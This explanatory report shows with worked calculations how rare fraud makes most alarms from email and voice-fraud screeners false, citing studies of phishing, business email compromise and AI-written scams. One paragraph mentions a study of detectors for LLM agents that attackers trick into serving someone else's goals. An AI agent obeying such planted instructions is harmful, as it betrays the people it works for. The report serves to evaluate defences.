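# Base rates and false alarms when AI screens for AI-generated fraud

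## What does a fraud screener do, and how are its errors counted?

A fraud screener is software that checks incoming emails or phone calls and flags those that are probably attempts to steal money, data or passwords. Email providers and security companies run such filters on nearly all business mail, and some firms now run detectors for artificial voices on their phone lines. Criminals also use AI to write messages and imitate people's voices. A screener can fail by letting a fraud through or by flagging an honest message. Honest messages vastly outnumber fraudulent ones, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

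In a typical case, Joe Barnes, who works at a company that uses the domain acme.com, receives an email with the subject line "Vendor Payment" under the name of his chief executive, Jane Smith. The email asks whether he is around and says she needs a wire transfer to go to a vendor as soon as possible. The sender's address ends in acrne.com, with "rn" in place of the "m". Cidon, Gavish and colleagues (2019) describe this real attack, with the names changed, in *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise*. They took it from the mail of customers of Barracuda Networks, the security company where most of them worked.

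An older kind of filter would find little to flag in this message, which has no infected attachment or link and did not go to hundreds of people at once. Barracuda's filter relies instead on the company's past email. A first classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) uses only the header to check whether Jane Smith's name usually appears with this address. A mismatch is suspicious but far from conclusive, because managers write from private accounts, an outside supplier may also be called Jane Smith, and services such as LinkedIn send notifications in employees' names. If the header looks like impersonation, a second classifier checks the text, treating words such as "urgent" and "ASAP" as signs of fraud. This arrangement, in which each detector examines only what the one before it flagged, is called a cascade.

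Cisco's filter turns clues of this sort into a single number. *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (Brabec, Šrajer and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 90 detectors, for such things as urgency, a request for credentials, or a sender who rarely writes to this recipient. Each detector gives a value between 0 and 1. The filter multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the filter flags the email. Most of the clues are weak on their own, since many honest emails are urgent. In one of the paper's examples, John asks Bob to tell him when he is free, because John needs something done. The same text could be an ordinary request from Bob's manager or the start of a fraud by a stranger posing as the manager, so the filter needs a record of who has written to whom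 before.

What happens after the score depends on the customer's settings. In Microsoft's email service, messages with a spam score of 5 or more go to the junk folder by default. Messages classed as phishing go to quarantine, a holding area outside the inbox, and recipients cannot release those the filter is most confident are phishing. According to Microsoft's guide to anti-phishing policies, an administrator can also list up to 350 people to protect from impersonation. If a message appears to imitate someone on the list, the filter can show the recipient a warning, move the message to junk, quarantine it, redirect it to someone else or delete it. The default policy lists no names and takes no action on impersonation, so this protection is off until someone turns it on.

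Security teams investigate some of the emails that Cisco's filter flags, so its designers wanted each verdict to list the detectors that had fired. Barracuda's designers wanted to spare their customers that work, so their filter quarantines suspect messages without review.

### The kinds of fraud and their cost

A phishing message poses as a trusted party to obtain credentials, data or money. The classic form is an email that imitates a bank and links to a fake login page, but phishing also works by text message and telephone.

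Business email compromise (BEC) is email fraud that impersonates a colleague, manager or supplier, often to obtain a payment. The email to Joe Barnes is an example. Cidon and colleagues sorted 3,000 such attacks by purpose. The attackers asked for a wire transfer in 47% of them, tried to get the recipient to click a link in 40%, and only tried to start a conversation in another 12%. In most of that last group, they asked for money after the first reply. In a smaller sample, the attackers posed as the chief executive or founder about 43% of the time. More than half of the recipients in that sample were neither executives nor staff in finance or personnel, so screening only the mail of people who handle money would not protect a company.

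In voice-clone fraud, a criminal trains software on recordings of a real person and has it speak a script in that person's voice over the phone. U.S. Bank's *AI Fraud*, a guide for business customers, says three to ten seconds of audio can be enough for a convincing copy. It describes a finance chief who transferred $243,000 after a call in what seemed to be the chief executive's voice. In "distress" scams, criminals use the same technique on private individuals, imitating a relative who supposedly needs money in an emergency.

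The most recent official figures for the United States are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Victims of internet crime reported losses of $20.9 billion for 2025, 26% more than the year before. Phishing was the most common complaint, with 191,561 reports, and one of the cheaper ones, with losses of $216 million, or about $1,100 per report. BEC accounted for 24,768 reports and $3.05 billion in losses, about $123,000 per report. Only investment fraud cost victims more in total. Reported losses to distress scams were a little over $5 million.

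These are losses that people noticed and chose to report. The FBI also files each complaint under only one crime type, so a phishing email that led to a fraudulent transfer may be counted as BEC and not as phishing. Complaints cannot be used to estimate what share of all email is fraudulent, the figure a screener's designers most need.

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Every screened item is either fraudulent or legitimate, and the filter either flags it or lets it pass. The table shows the four possible outcomes for an imaginary filter that screens one million emails. It assumes that one email in 50,000 is an attack, a slightly higher rate than Cidon and colleagues found for BEC in their data.

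| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives, or misses) | 20 |
| Legitimate | 64 (false positives) | 999,916 (true negatives) | 999,980 |
| Total | 80 | 999,920 | 1,000,000 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all screened items that really are fraudulent: 20 out of 1,000,000, or 0.002%.
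- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of fraudulent items that the detector flags: 16 out of 20, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that the detector wrongly flags: 64 out of 999,980, or 0.0064%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are fraudulent: 16 out of 80, or 20%.

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both count false alarms, but they divide by different totals. The false positive rate is the share of honest emails that the filter stops, which matters to the people sending them, while an analyst opening alarms needs to know precision, the share of alarms that are real. A detector can do very well on one and poorly on the other. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) reports on a detector for phishing sent from hijacked accounts inside a company. It wrongly flagged only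 one in 277,000 emails sent by employees, yet its precision was 23.3%, so about three in four alarms were false. The paper still describes the detector as usable because it raised few alarms.

Published false positive rates are not all calculated the same way. Cidon and colleagues divide false positives by all email rather than legitimate email alone. The two rates are almost identical when attacks are this rare, but in a test set where half the items were fraudulent, the first would be half the second. Converting a rate into alarms per day makes it easier to interpret. Cidon and colleagues assumed a company of 10,000 people who each receive about 100 emails a day, or a million in total. They aimed for a false positive rate below one in a million so that the company would see about one false alarm a day.

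The threshold is the score above which a detector raises an alarm, and all of these measures except the base rate depend on it. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also stops more legitimate mail. Microsoft offers customers four settings for phishing, from "Standard" to "Most aggressive", and warns that the chance of false positives grows with each step. A claim about recall means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold, because a filter that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

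To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use a summary figure. For voice detectors, this is usually the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive rate equals the miss rate. At that threshold, a detector with an equal error rate of 5% flags 5% of genuine voices and misses 5% of synthetic ones. Another summary figure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent item scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Neither figure accounts for the base rate, so an analyst cannot work out from either one alone how many alarms will be real.

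### Why "99% accurate" says little

Accuracy is the share of all items, fraudulent and legitimate, that the detector classifies correctly. Advertisements tend to quote it, but it is close to useless for rare events. The imaginary filter in the table classifies 999,932 of the million emails correctly, an accuracy of 99.9932%. A filter that never flags anything would be wrong only about the 20 attacks, so its accuracy would be higher, at 99.998%, even though it stops no attacks and the first filter stops 16.

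A filter with an accuracy of exactly 99% would be far worse than either. It would make 10,000 mistakes in a million emails. Only 20 of those emails are attacks, so at least 9,980 of the mistakes must be honest emails wrongly flagged.

The problem also affects how engineers build filters. Cidon and colleagues note that a classifier trained on ordinary mail can label every email legitimate, since that answer is nearly always correct. To prevent this, they reduced the number of legitimate emails in their training data.

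Recall and precision avoid the trap, but precision is easier to measure. A company can estimate precision by having staff check a random sample of flagged emails, as Cisco's team does. Measuring recall requires knowing how many attacks got through, which nobody knows. Customer reports help, but some customers report much more than others, and victims who never notice a fraud don't report it. Any recall figure for a filter in use is therefore a share of the attacks that somebody found, and the true figure is probably lower. Brabec and colleagues conclude that recall is impossible to measure in practice, so they keep precision high and try to increase the share of all email that the filter flags. They reason that if precision stays the same while the filter flags more, it must be catching more attacks.

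### Detecting fraud and detecting AI

Whether a message is fraudulent is a separate question from whether AI wrote it. The email to Joe Barnes is fraudulent, but it dates from 2019 or earlier, before chatbots were in general use. If a supplier uses a chatbot to draft a genuine payment reminder, no filter should stop it.

The FBI records the type of crime separately from any mention of AI. An analyst first assigns a crime type and can then add the label "AI Related", which means only that the complaint contains some reference to artificial intelligence. For 2025 the label covers 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 70% of it from investment fraud. Within business email compromise (BEC), it covers 135 complaints and $30 million, roughly 1% of BEC losses. U.S. Bank's guide describes the 22,000 complaints as scams with AI-generated voice or video, but the FBI's definition is much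 broader. The label can also miss cases, because a victim who does not realise that a chatbot wrote the messages has no reason to mention AI. The FBI suspects that this is true of many investment scam victims.

From here on, this report is mainly about detecting fraud, with AI authorship as possible evidence of it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more common AI is in fraudulent messages than in honest ones. If AI wrote half of all fraudulent emails and half of all legitimate ones, even a perfect detector of AI text would be worthless as a fraud filter, because it would flag the same share of each. A reliable detection of a cloned voice on the phone would be much stronger evidence, because few honest callers have any reason to use an artificial copy of the chief executive's voice. But the detector would miss a criminal who imitated the executive without AI.

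## Why do most alarms turn out false when fraud is rare?

Most alarms turn out false because a filter has far more legitimate emails to flag by mistake than fraudulent ones to catch. In the earlier example, 20 of a million emails, or one in 50,000, are attacks. A filter with a recall of 95% catches 19 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,980 legitimate emails. An analyst who opens all 1,019 alarms will find 19 attacks, a precision of 1.9%.

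By the usual standards this is a good filter. It decides correctly on 99.9% of all emails and misses a single attack.

### Bayes' theorem and the odds of a true alarm

The same calculation works for any numbers. Out of N emails, N × base rate are fraudulent, and the filter flags a share of them equal to its recall. The other N × (1 − base rate) are legitimate, and the filter flags a share of those equal to its false positive rate. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives precision, and N cancels out:

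precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

This is a case of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In the usual notation, recall is P(alarm | fraud), the probability of an alarm given that the email is fraudulent. Precision is P(fraud | alarm), the probability of fraud given that there was an alarm. The theorem links the two:

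P(fraud | alarm) = P(fraud) × P(alarm | fraud) ÷ P(alarm)

P(fraud) is the base rate, and precision cannot be calculated from recall without it. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they ignore it and assume that if a detector catches 95% of fraud, about 95% of its alarms must be correct.

The arithmetic gets easier with odds, the ratio of fraudulent items to legitimate ones. Dividing true alarms by false alarms gives:

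odds that an alarm is true = odds of fraud before screening × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

In the example, the odds of fraud before screening are 20 to 999,980, or 1 to 49,999. The term in brackets, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is 0.95 ÷ 0.001 = 950. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 53, or a precision of 1.9%, as before.

The first term describes the mail and the second describes the detector. A likelihood ratio of 950 is strong evidence, because an alarm from this filter makes fraud more than 900 times as probable as before. But fraud was so rare to begin with that it is still improbable after an alarm. For an alarm to be as likely true as false, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 50,000, which at 95% recall means 19 false positives in the million emails. As an approximation, when recall is high, at least half the alarms are real only if the false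 positive rate is no higher than the base rate.

The table keeps recall at 95% and varies the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms per million emails | True alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 19 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 19 | 16% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 19 | 66% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 19 | 95% |

To reach 95% precision, the filter can raise at most about one false positive per million emails. Better recall hardly improves precision. If the filter with a 0.1% false positive rate caught all 20 attacks, its precision would rise from 1.9% to 2.0%, whereas halving its false positive rate would raise precision to 3.7%. A filter that caught only 10 of the attacks but raised 5 false alarms would have a precision of 67%. Designers who care about precision therefore often accept lower recall in exchange for a lower false positive rate.

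Emails that pass the filter are almost certainly legitimate, since only one of the roughly 999,000 is an attack. But that was also true of any email before screening, when 99.998% were legitimate.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The best-known version of this argument in computer security is Axelsson (1999), *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which applied Bayes' theorem to software that searches a network's activity logs for signs of intruders. Axelsson began with a medical example in which a test is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson noted that this answer often surprises people, including him.

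Axelsson then imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. That makes 20 suspicious records in a million, or 2 in 100,000, the same base rate as in the email example. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66%. (The paper prints "0.66%", but then describes it as about two thirds of all alarms.) With a recall of 70%, which he thought more realistic, precision falls to 58%. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it is about 2% at best.

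Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms, and much less by how well it recognises attacks. He doubted that any detector of the time could reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and still catch more than half of the intrusions. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would write more log records and intrusions would probably not increase as quickly.

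The weak point in Axelsson's argument is the base rate, because he had no measurements of how often intruders attacked such a site. He called his probabilities "subjective" and asked for future work to replace them with observed frequencies. He also did not test his belief that a security officer would soon learn to ignore alarms that were mostly false. The number of alarms also depends on what counts as one item. Axelsson treated ten log records as one event, so a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 gave 100 false alarms a day, rather than the 1,000 it would have given if he had counted each record separately. Grouping records reduces the officer's workload but doesn't change precision, because the number of items counted as intrusions falls by the same factor. The formula holds despite these objections, but finding which row of the table a real system belongs in requires measurement.

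### Converting a published score

Published tests of phishing detectors rarely use samples that resemble ordinary mail. *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (Lee, 2025) tested four large language models on 4,904 phishing emails and 1,962 legitimate ones, so about 70% of the set was phishing. The best of the four, Meta's Llama-3.1-70b, flagged 4,806 of the phishing emails (98.0% recall) and 93 of the legitimate ones (a 4.7% false positive rate), so its precision was 98.1%.

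In the odds form, the likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.047, or about 21. The odds of phishing in Lee's set were 2.5 to 1 before screening, so they were about 52 to 1 after an alarm, which is the 98.1% precision. In mail with one attack in 50,000, the same ratio gives odds of about 1 to 2,400 after an alarm, a precision of 0.04%. Out of a million emails, the model would flag all or nearly all of the 20 attacks and about 47,000 legitimate messages. In Cidon and colleagues' imaginary company of 10,000 people, a million emails is one day's mail, so each person would have nearly five emails wrongly flagged every day.

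A poor detector can still have high precision when most of the emails in the test set are phishing. Mistral-large, another of Lee's four models, flagged 68% of the legitimate emails and still had a precision of 79%. A program that flagged every email would have had a precision of 71%, the share of phishing in the test set.

The conversion assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when the mail changes. A different base rate alone wouldn't change them, but different kinds of fraudulent or honest messages could. Lee took the legitimate emails, some of them written by a chatbot, from public collections and kept only messages of 500 to 2,000 characters. Receipts, calendar invitations and one-line replies might be easier or harder for the model to classify. Lee also found emails labelled as phishing that showed none of the usual signs, so some of the labels may be wrong.

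In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured how much a detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks, depends on the harmless examples used to test it. Their detectors look for hijacked AI agents. These are LLMs that use tools such as email or payment services and that an attacker has tricked into serving someone else's goal. With 2% of sessions under attack and the threshold fixed, one detector had a precision of 7.6%. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that looked suspicious moved its precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

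A converted precision could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of three. An error of that size makes little practical difference for Llama-3.1, because its false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of about 2,400 before half of its alarms were real.

Many tests still use implausibly high base rates. Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs*, compared four AI systems on 1,500 emails, 49% of them phishing. The winner, a commercial decision model named Jev, had 98% recall and 71% precision. Those figures imply that it flagged about 38% of the legitimate emails, which is too many for use in any inbox.

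*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two sets of emails with different base rates. On the first set, which was half phishing, GPT-4o classified 95% of emails correctly and Claude Sonnet 4 classified 94%. On the second, which was 10% phishing, the models had the same instructions, but only 58% of the emails GPT-4o flagged were phishing, and 68% of those Claude Sonnet 4 flagged. Hasan and colleagues describe the second set as realistic, but its base rate is still 5,000 times that of the million-email example, and it held only 20 phishing emails.

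Researchers in the field have known about the problem for years. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), a catalogue of common mistakes, lists the base-rate fallacy separately from the use of unsuitable measures. Reporting only accuracy is the wrong choice of measure, but a researcher can also misread a good measure, for example by reporting a correct false positive rate of 1% and then calling the detector ready for use without asking how rare attacks are.

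### Phishing websites at lower base rates

Converting old scores is a substitute for testing detectors on data where fraud is rare. *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) ran such a test for phishing websites, the fake login pages that many phishing emails link to. The team, from the software company OpenText, collected about 617,000 web pages, 250,000 of them phishing. Most of the legitimate pages came from the anonymised browsing records of users of its Webroot security software, so they resemble what people actually visit.

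Dalton and colleagues trained their detectors on older pages and tested them on newer ones. They removed test pages that closely resembled training pages, since a detector could have recognised those from memory, and discarded some of the easiest phishing pages to spot. Then they drew test sets in which phishing made up between 5% and 0.05% of the pages. Sets with only a handful of phishing pages give erratic results, so they averaged over many sets, 586 of them at the lowest base rate.

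They compared four detectors. The linear model adds up weighted clues from the page and its address, and a small neural network uses the same clues. GTE is a language model they trained further on their own phishing data. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose LLM, had no special training. The table gives each one's precision at the threshold where it catches 90% of the phishing pages.

| Base rate | Linear model | Small neural network | GTE | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
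|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 90% | 90% | 97% | 94% |
| 5% | 60% | 61% | 86% | 79% |
| 1% | 22% | 23% | 54% | 41% |
| 0.5% | 12% | 13% | 37% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 16% | 7.2% |
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 8.9% | 3.9% |

At a base rate of 24%, all four detectors look ready for use, and the gap between the best and the worst is small. At 0.05%, the best is wrong in about ten of every eleven alarms and the worst in 66 of every 67. The detectors did not get worse. Solving the formula for the false positive rate gives between about 0.5% and 0.8% for GTE at every base rate, and around 3% for the linear model. This roughly sixfold difference barely affects precision when phishing is common, but it accounts for nearly all of the gap in precision when phishing is rare.

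Dalton and colleagues attribute most of the strong results in earlier work on phishing websites to unrealistically high base rates, and they name three well-known detectors whose developers tested them on sets that were half phishing. The lowest base rate they tested themselves, one page in 2,000, is still 25 times the email example's rate of one in 50,000. At that lower rate, GTE's error rates would give a precision well below 1%. Some phishing sites also hide from automated visitors, so the collection may lean towards less sophisticated sites that are easier to detect, which could make the results too favourable.

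### What ROC curves hide

Researchers usually present a detector's performance as a curve, because a single pair of error rates describes only one threshold. The most popular is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which has the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis, with one point for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is called the AUC.

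Neither axis involves the base rate, so the curve looks the same whether fraud makes up half of all items or one in 50,000. When fraud is rare, the thresholds that matter also lie very close to the left edge. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, a false positive rate of 0.1% is a tenth of a millimetre from the edge, and a rate of one in a million is a thousand times closer. No reader could tell these two points apart, yet in the million-email example the first gives a precision of 1.9% and the second gives 95%.

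A precision-recall curve has recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis, again with one point per threshold. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated detectors on 1,000 positive items mixed with either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. The ROC curves were the same in both cases, but the precision-recall curves were lower on the larger set. At one threshold, a detector found 500 of the positives and raised 160 false alarms on the smaller set, so about 75% of its alarms were right. On the larger set, it raised 1,600 false alarms, and only about 25% of its alarms were right.

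They found the same thing with real software that finds genes for microRNA, a type of small regulatory molecule. On a set with 111 genuine genes and 13,444 false candidates, the program with the best AUC scored 0.886, which most readers would consider good. But the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.054, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score about 0.008. Abbasi and colleagues report a similar contrast, with an AUC of 0.879 for their detector that had a precision of 7.6%.

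The ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information once the base rate is known. *Resolving power* (2023), a statistical comparison of such measures, cites a proof that each point on one corresponds to exactly one point on the other. The precision-recall curve shows precision directly, but it is valid only for the base rate of the data behind it. Lee's set would have given an excellent precision-recall curve. A researcher can redraw the curve for a lower base rate by putting each threshold's recall and false positive rate into the formula for precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends reporting precision at several base rates. In its example of protection against faked video and voice calls, precision varies more than tenfold with the base rate while the area under the ROC curve stays the same. If one call in a thousand is an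 attack, a defence that leaves 99.9% of honest calls undisturbed has a precision of 47.4%.

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the choice between the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve depends on how serious each kind of error is. They reject the claim, which they found in 424 publications, that the precision-recall area is always the better score when one class is rare. They show mathematically that the ROC area counts every corrected mistake equally, while the precision-recall area gives more weight to corrections among the highest-scoring items. If a miss is very serious, as in cancer screening, they recommend the ROC area even when the disease is rare. If false positives are much worse than misses, they recommend the precision-recall area, except where the detector must serve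 several groups equally well, because it favours the group with the higher base rate.

The precision-recall area suits a fraud filter that can raise very few alarms, because the highest-scoring items matter most. A company whose finance staff receive most of the attacks should still check that a larger area does not come only from their mail. Any single area can also mislead about a particular threshold. At the lowest base rate in the *PhreshPhish* test, Gemini had the smallest area of the four detectors, less than half that of the linear model. But at 90% recall, its precision was more than twice the linear model's, as the table shows. The linear model was more precise at stricter thresholds, where it caught fewer of the phishing pages. A buyer who needs 90% recall would therefore pick the wrong detector by comparing areas.

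*Resolving power* warns that precision-recall curves are imprecise when the data contain few positives. Because fraud is rare, a realistic test set has to be very large to contain enough of them.

### How many clean emails does a test need?

The sample of legitimate emails also has to be large. Suppose a developer tests a filter on 1,962 legitimate emails, as many as Lee used, and the filter flags none. The observed false positive rate is zero, but the true rate could be well above that.

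Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect, and they use a shortcut known as the rule of three. If an event does not occur in n trials, its true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The reasoning is short. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance that a filter gets through n legitimate emails without a false alarm is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The largest p still compatible with the result is the one for which that chance is 5%:

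(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small clinical trials, gives the general form of this equation. When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

For the 1,962 emails, the limit is 3 ÷ 1,962, or about 0.15%. The flawless filter could still raise some 1,500 false alarms per million emails, and with 95% recall its precision could be as low as 1.2%. Testing on the 180 legitimate emails in Hasan and colleagues' second set could not have shown a rate below 1.7%, even with no false alarms. To show that a filter wrongly flags no more than one email in a million, a developer needs to test it on about three million legitimate emails without a false alarm. If there is one false alarm, the developer needs about 4.7 million.

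Staff can run the filter on three million live emails and check only the ones it flags, because all the false positives are among them. In a company that receives a million emails a day, three days without a false alarm would be enough. An academic researcher with a public collection of a few thousand emails cannot do this, so the published tests described here have little bearing on whether a detector could work at a base rate of one in 50,000.

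Counting false alarms requires careful checking. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them not to trust a count of zero side effects until they have asked how thoroughly the researchers looked. A filter that quarantines mail without review, like Barracuda's, may appear to have no false positives only because nobody noticed that an honest email was missing.

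Three million emails is a minimum, because the rule also assumes that the emails are independent of one another and resemble future mail. Three mid-month days may miss the urgent payment requests that arrive at the end of a quarter, which are the honest emails most likely to look like fraud. Many emails are also near copies. If a payroll provider sends the same notice to 10,000 employees, the filter will probably flag all of them or none, and the testers learn little more from 10,000 copies than from one.

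## How rare is fraud, and how much of it is made with AI?

Published base rates for fraudulent email range from less than one in 37 million to more than one in ten, mostly because people counted different things at different points in delivery. The most useful figure for BEC is Barracuda's, at fewer than one email in 50,000. Estimates of the share of fraudulent email written by AI also vary widely, from under 5% to over 80%. The best-documented estimate is that AI wrote at least 14% of BEC emails in April 2025.

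### Base rates in email

Barracuda's figure comes from Cidon and colleagues, who had a year of mail from 1,500 customers, with 2.5 billion emails in 2 million mailboxes. At their rate, that collection would hold fewer than 50,000 attacks, or less than one a year for every 40 mailboxes. Barracuda's software reads each email as it enters the mailbox, so the count leaves out attacks that Microsoft's or Google's filter had already blocked. It also includes only attacks in which an outsider posed as an employee of the company. It excludes criminals who posed as a supplier or wrote from a colleague's hijacked account, so the rate for BEC in the wider sense must be higher.

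*Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) examines spearphishing, a rarer fraud in which phishing is aimed at particular people, in this case to steal their passwords. The researchers had records of all 372,530,595 emails that staff at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a large US research centre, sent or received between March 2013 and January 2017. The laboratory knew of fewer than ten spearphishing attacks among them, which is less than one in 37 million. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would have raised about 370,000 false alarms.

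That rate is about 700 times lower than Barracuda's, but the laboratory wasn't necessarily 700 times safer. Its incident records covered successful attacks, in which an employee had followed the link and given away a password. Ho and colleagues' detector found six of the seven known cases, plus two successful attacks that the laboratory had missed and nine failed ones. Counting all 18 attacks raises the rate to one in 21 million, and nobody knows how many other failed attempts went unnoticed. The email total also includes outgoing mail and mail between colleagues, which lowers the rate of attacks from outside.

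In *The New Face of Fraud*, a press release about the second quarter of 2024, the security company VIPRE reported that it had processed 1.8 billion emails, classed 226 million of them as spam and attributed 49% of the spam to BEC. That makes about 111 million BEC emails, or 6% of all mail, more than 3,000 times Barracuda's rate. VIPRE probably applies the label to a lot of mail that Cidon and colleagues would have called plain spam. It may also see mail before other filters have removed anything, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because ordinary filters tend to miss BEC.

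Other figures cover only malicious email. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025 were conversational attacks, which ask for a reply or a routine business action and need no link or attachment. A type of attack can therefore be common among the attacks a security team handles but very rare in email as a whole. APWG (2026), an industry association that collects reports of phishing, counted 83,951 phishing email campaigns in the second quarter of 2026, up from 35,583 in the first. It has no count of legitimate email for comparison. Mail systems sometimes stop users from forwarding phishing emails to the association, so its totals depend partly on how many reports get through.

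The base rate is much higher among emails that people have reported as suspicious. In a 2025 trial at Microsoft, about 12% of the emails that employees reported were malicious.

| Source | Attacks counted | Out of | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Known spearphishing for passwords | All mail into, out of and within one laboratory | Under 1 in 37 million |
| Cidon and colleagues | Outsiders posing as employees | Mail entering customers' mailboxes | Under 1 in 50,000 |
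| VIPRE | Emails labelled BEC | All mail the company processed | About 1 in 16 |
| Microsoft trial | Malicious emails of any kind | Emails that employees reported | About 1 in 8 |

### Why the base rate changes at each stage

An email usually goes through several checks, each of which changes the base rate for the next. The mail provider blocks what it recognises, a second product such as Barracuda's may examine the rest, and employees report some of what reaches them.

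Suppose that one in 1,000 of the emails a provider receives is fraudulent, so a million emails contain 1,000 frauds. A detector with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise 950 true alarms and 999 false ones, a precision of 49%. If the provider's own filter has already removed 980 of the frauds, the same detector screens about a million emails with only 20 frauds, as in the earlier example, and its precision drops to 1.9%. In practice it would probably do worse, because the 20 remaining frauds are the ones that were hardest to recognise. A company that adds a second filter may therefore be disappointed by a product that did well on unfiltered mail, partly because the first filter has already removed most of the fraud.

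The base rate rises again among emails that employees report. When 12% of the reported items are malicious, the odds of fraud are 12 to 88. The detector will wrongly flag a larger share of the honest emails in this group, because employees report the ones that look like fraud. With a false positive rate of 5% and a recall of 80% on reported mail, precision would be 69%. Using the example's likelihood ratio of 950 would be too optimistic, since it would raise the odds to about 130 to 1, a precision of over 99%. Even 69% is far better than 1.9%, but the detector now screens only the attacks that somebody noticed.

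The laboratory's records allow a similar calculation with real numbers. Only about 2 million of its 372.5 million emails contained a link that someone clicked. Stealing a password in this way requires a click, so all nine successful attacks found should be among those 2 million, if the network monitor recorded the clicks. Checking only those emails would raise the base rate of successful attacks from one in 41 million to one in 226,000, but the alarm would come after the click.

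### How much malicious email does AI write?

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful estimate. The team, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, included Asaf Cidon and Grant Ho, who led the Barracuda and Berkeley studies. The team analysed hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails that Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

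The researchers' main difficulty was that nobody can tell for certain whether a given email came from a large language model (LLM). To measure each detector's false positive rate, they used emails sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People wrote practically all email before then, so an AI-text detector that flags one of these emails has almost certainly made a mistake. The researchers also had LLMs write a varied set of emails to test how well the detectors recognised AI-generated text.

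Hao and colleagues ran three detectors on the whole collection, and all three showed a steady rise in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release. Their main estimate, which they describe as conservative, comes from the most precise detector. By that estimate, LLMs had written at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the BEC emails by April 2025.

The 51% covers all spam, including a lot of unwanted advertising, so it is not a share of fraud. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, the company's own account of the study, links the lower figure for BEC to the nature of the attack, which typically asks one senior person for a payment. A criminal who writes only a few such emails saves little time by using a chatbot. Part of the difference may also come from the AI-text detectors, which have very little text to judge in a short email. One attack in Cidon and colleagues' paper is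 a single line asking whether Joe is available for something urgent.

The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but they conveyed no more urgency. Some of the spam messages were reworded versions of one another. In comments published by Columbia, Hao concluded that attackers mostly use AI to write better emails and have not changed their strategies.

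The estimate covers only emails that Barracuda caught. If AI-written attacks escape its filter more often than others, their share of all attacks is higher than 14%. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, and criminals writing in other languages may use AI more or less often. The false positive rate comes from 2022, and it would now be too low if human writers have since picked up the chatbots' style. The share was still growing when the data ended in April 2025, so it is probably higher today.

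### Correcting a measured share for the detector's errors

The share of emails that a detector flags as AI-written is not the share that AI wrote. The flagged emails include some human ones, and the detector misses some of the AI's. If its error rates are known, a short calculation corrects for both:

flagged share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Recall here refers to AI-written emails and the false positive rate to human-written ones, whether or not they are fraudulent. Solving for the true share gives:

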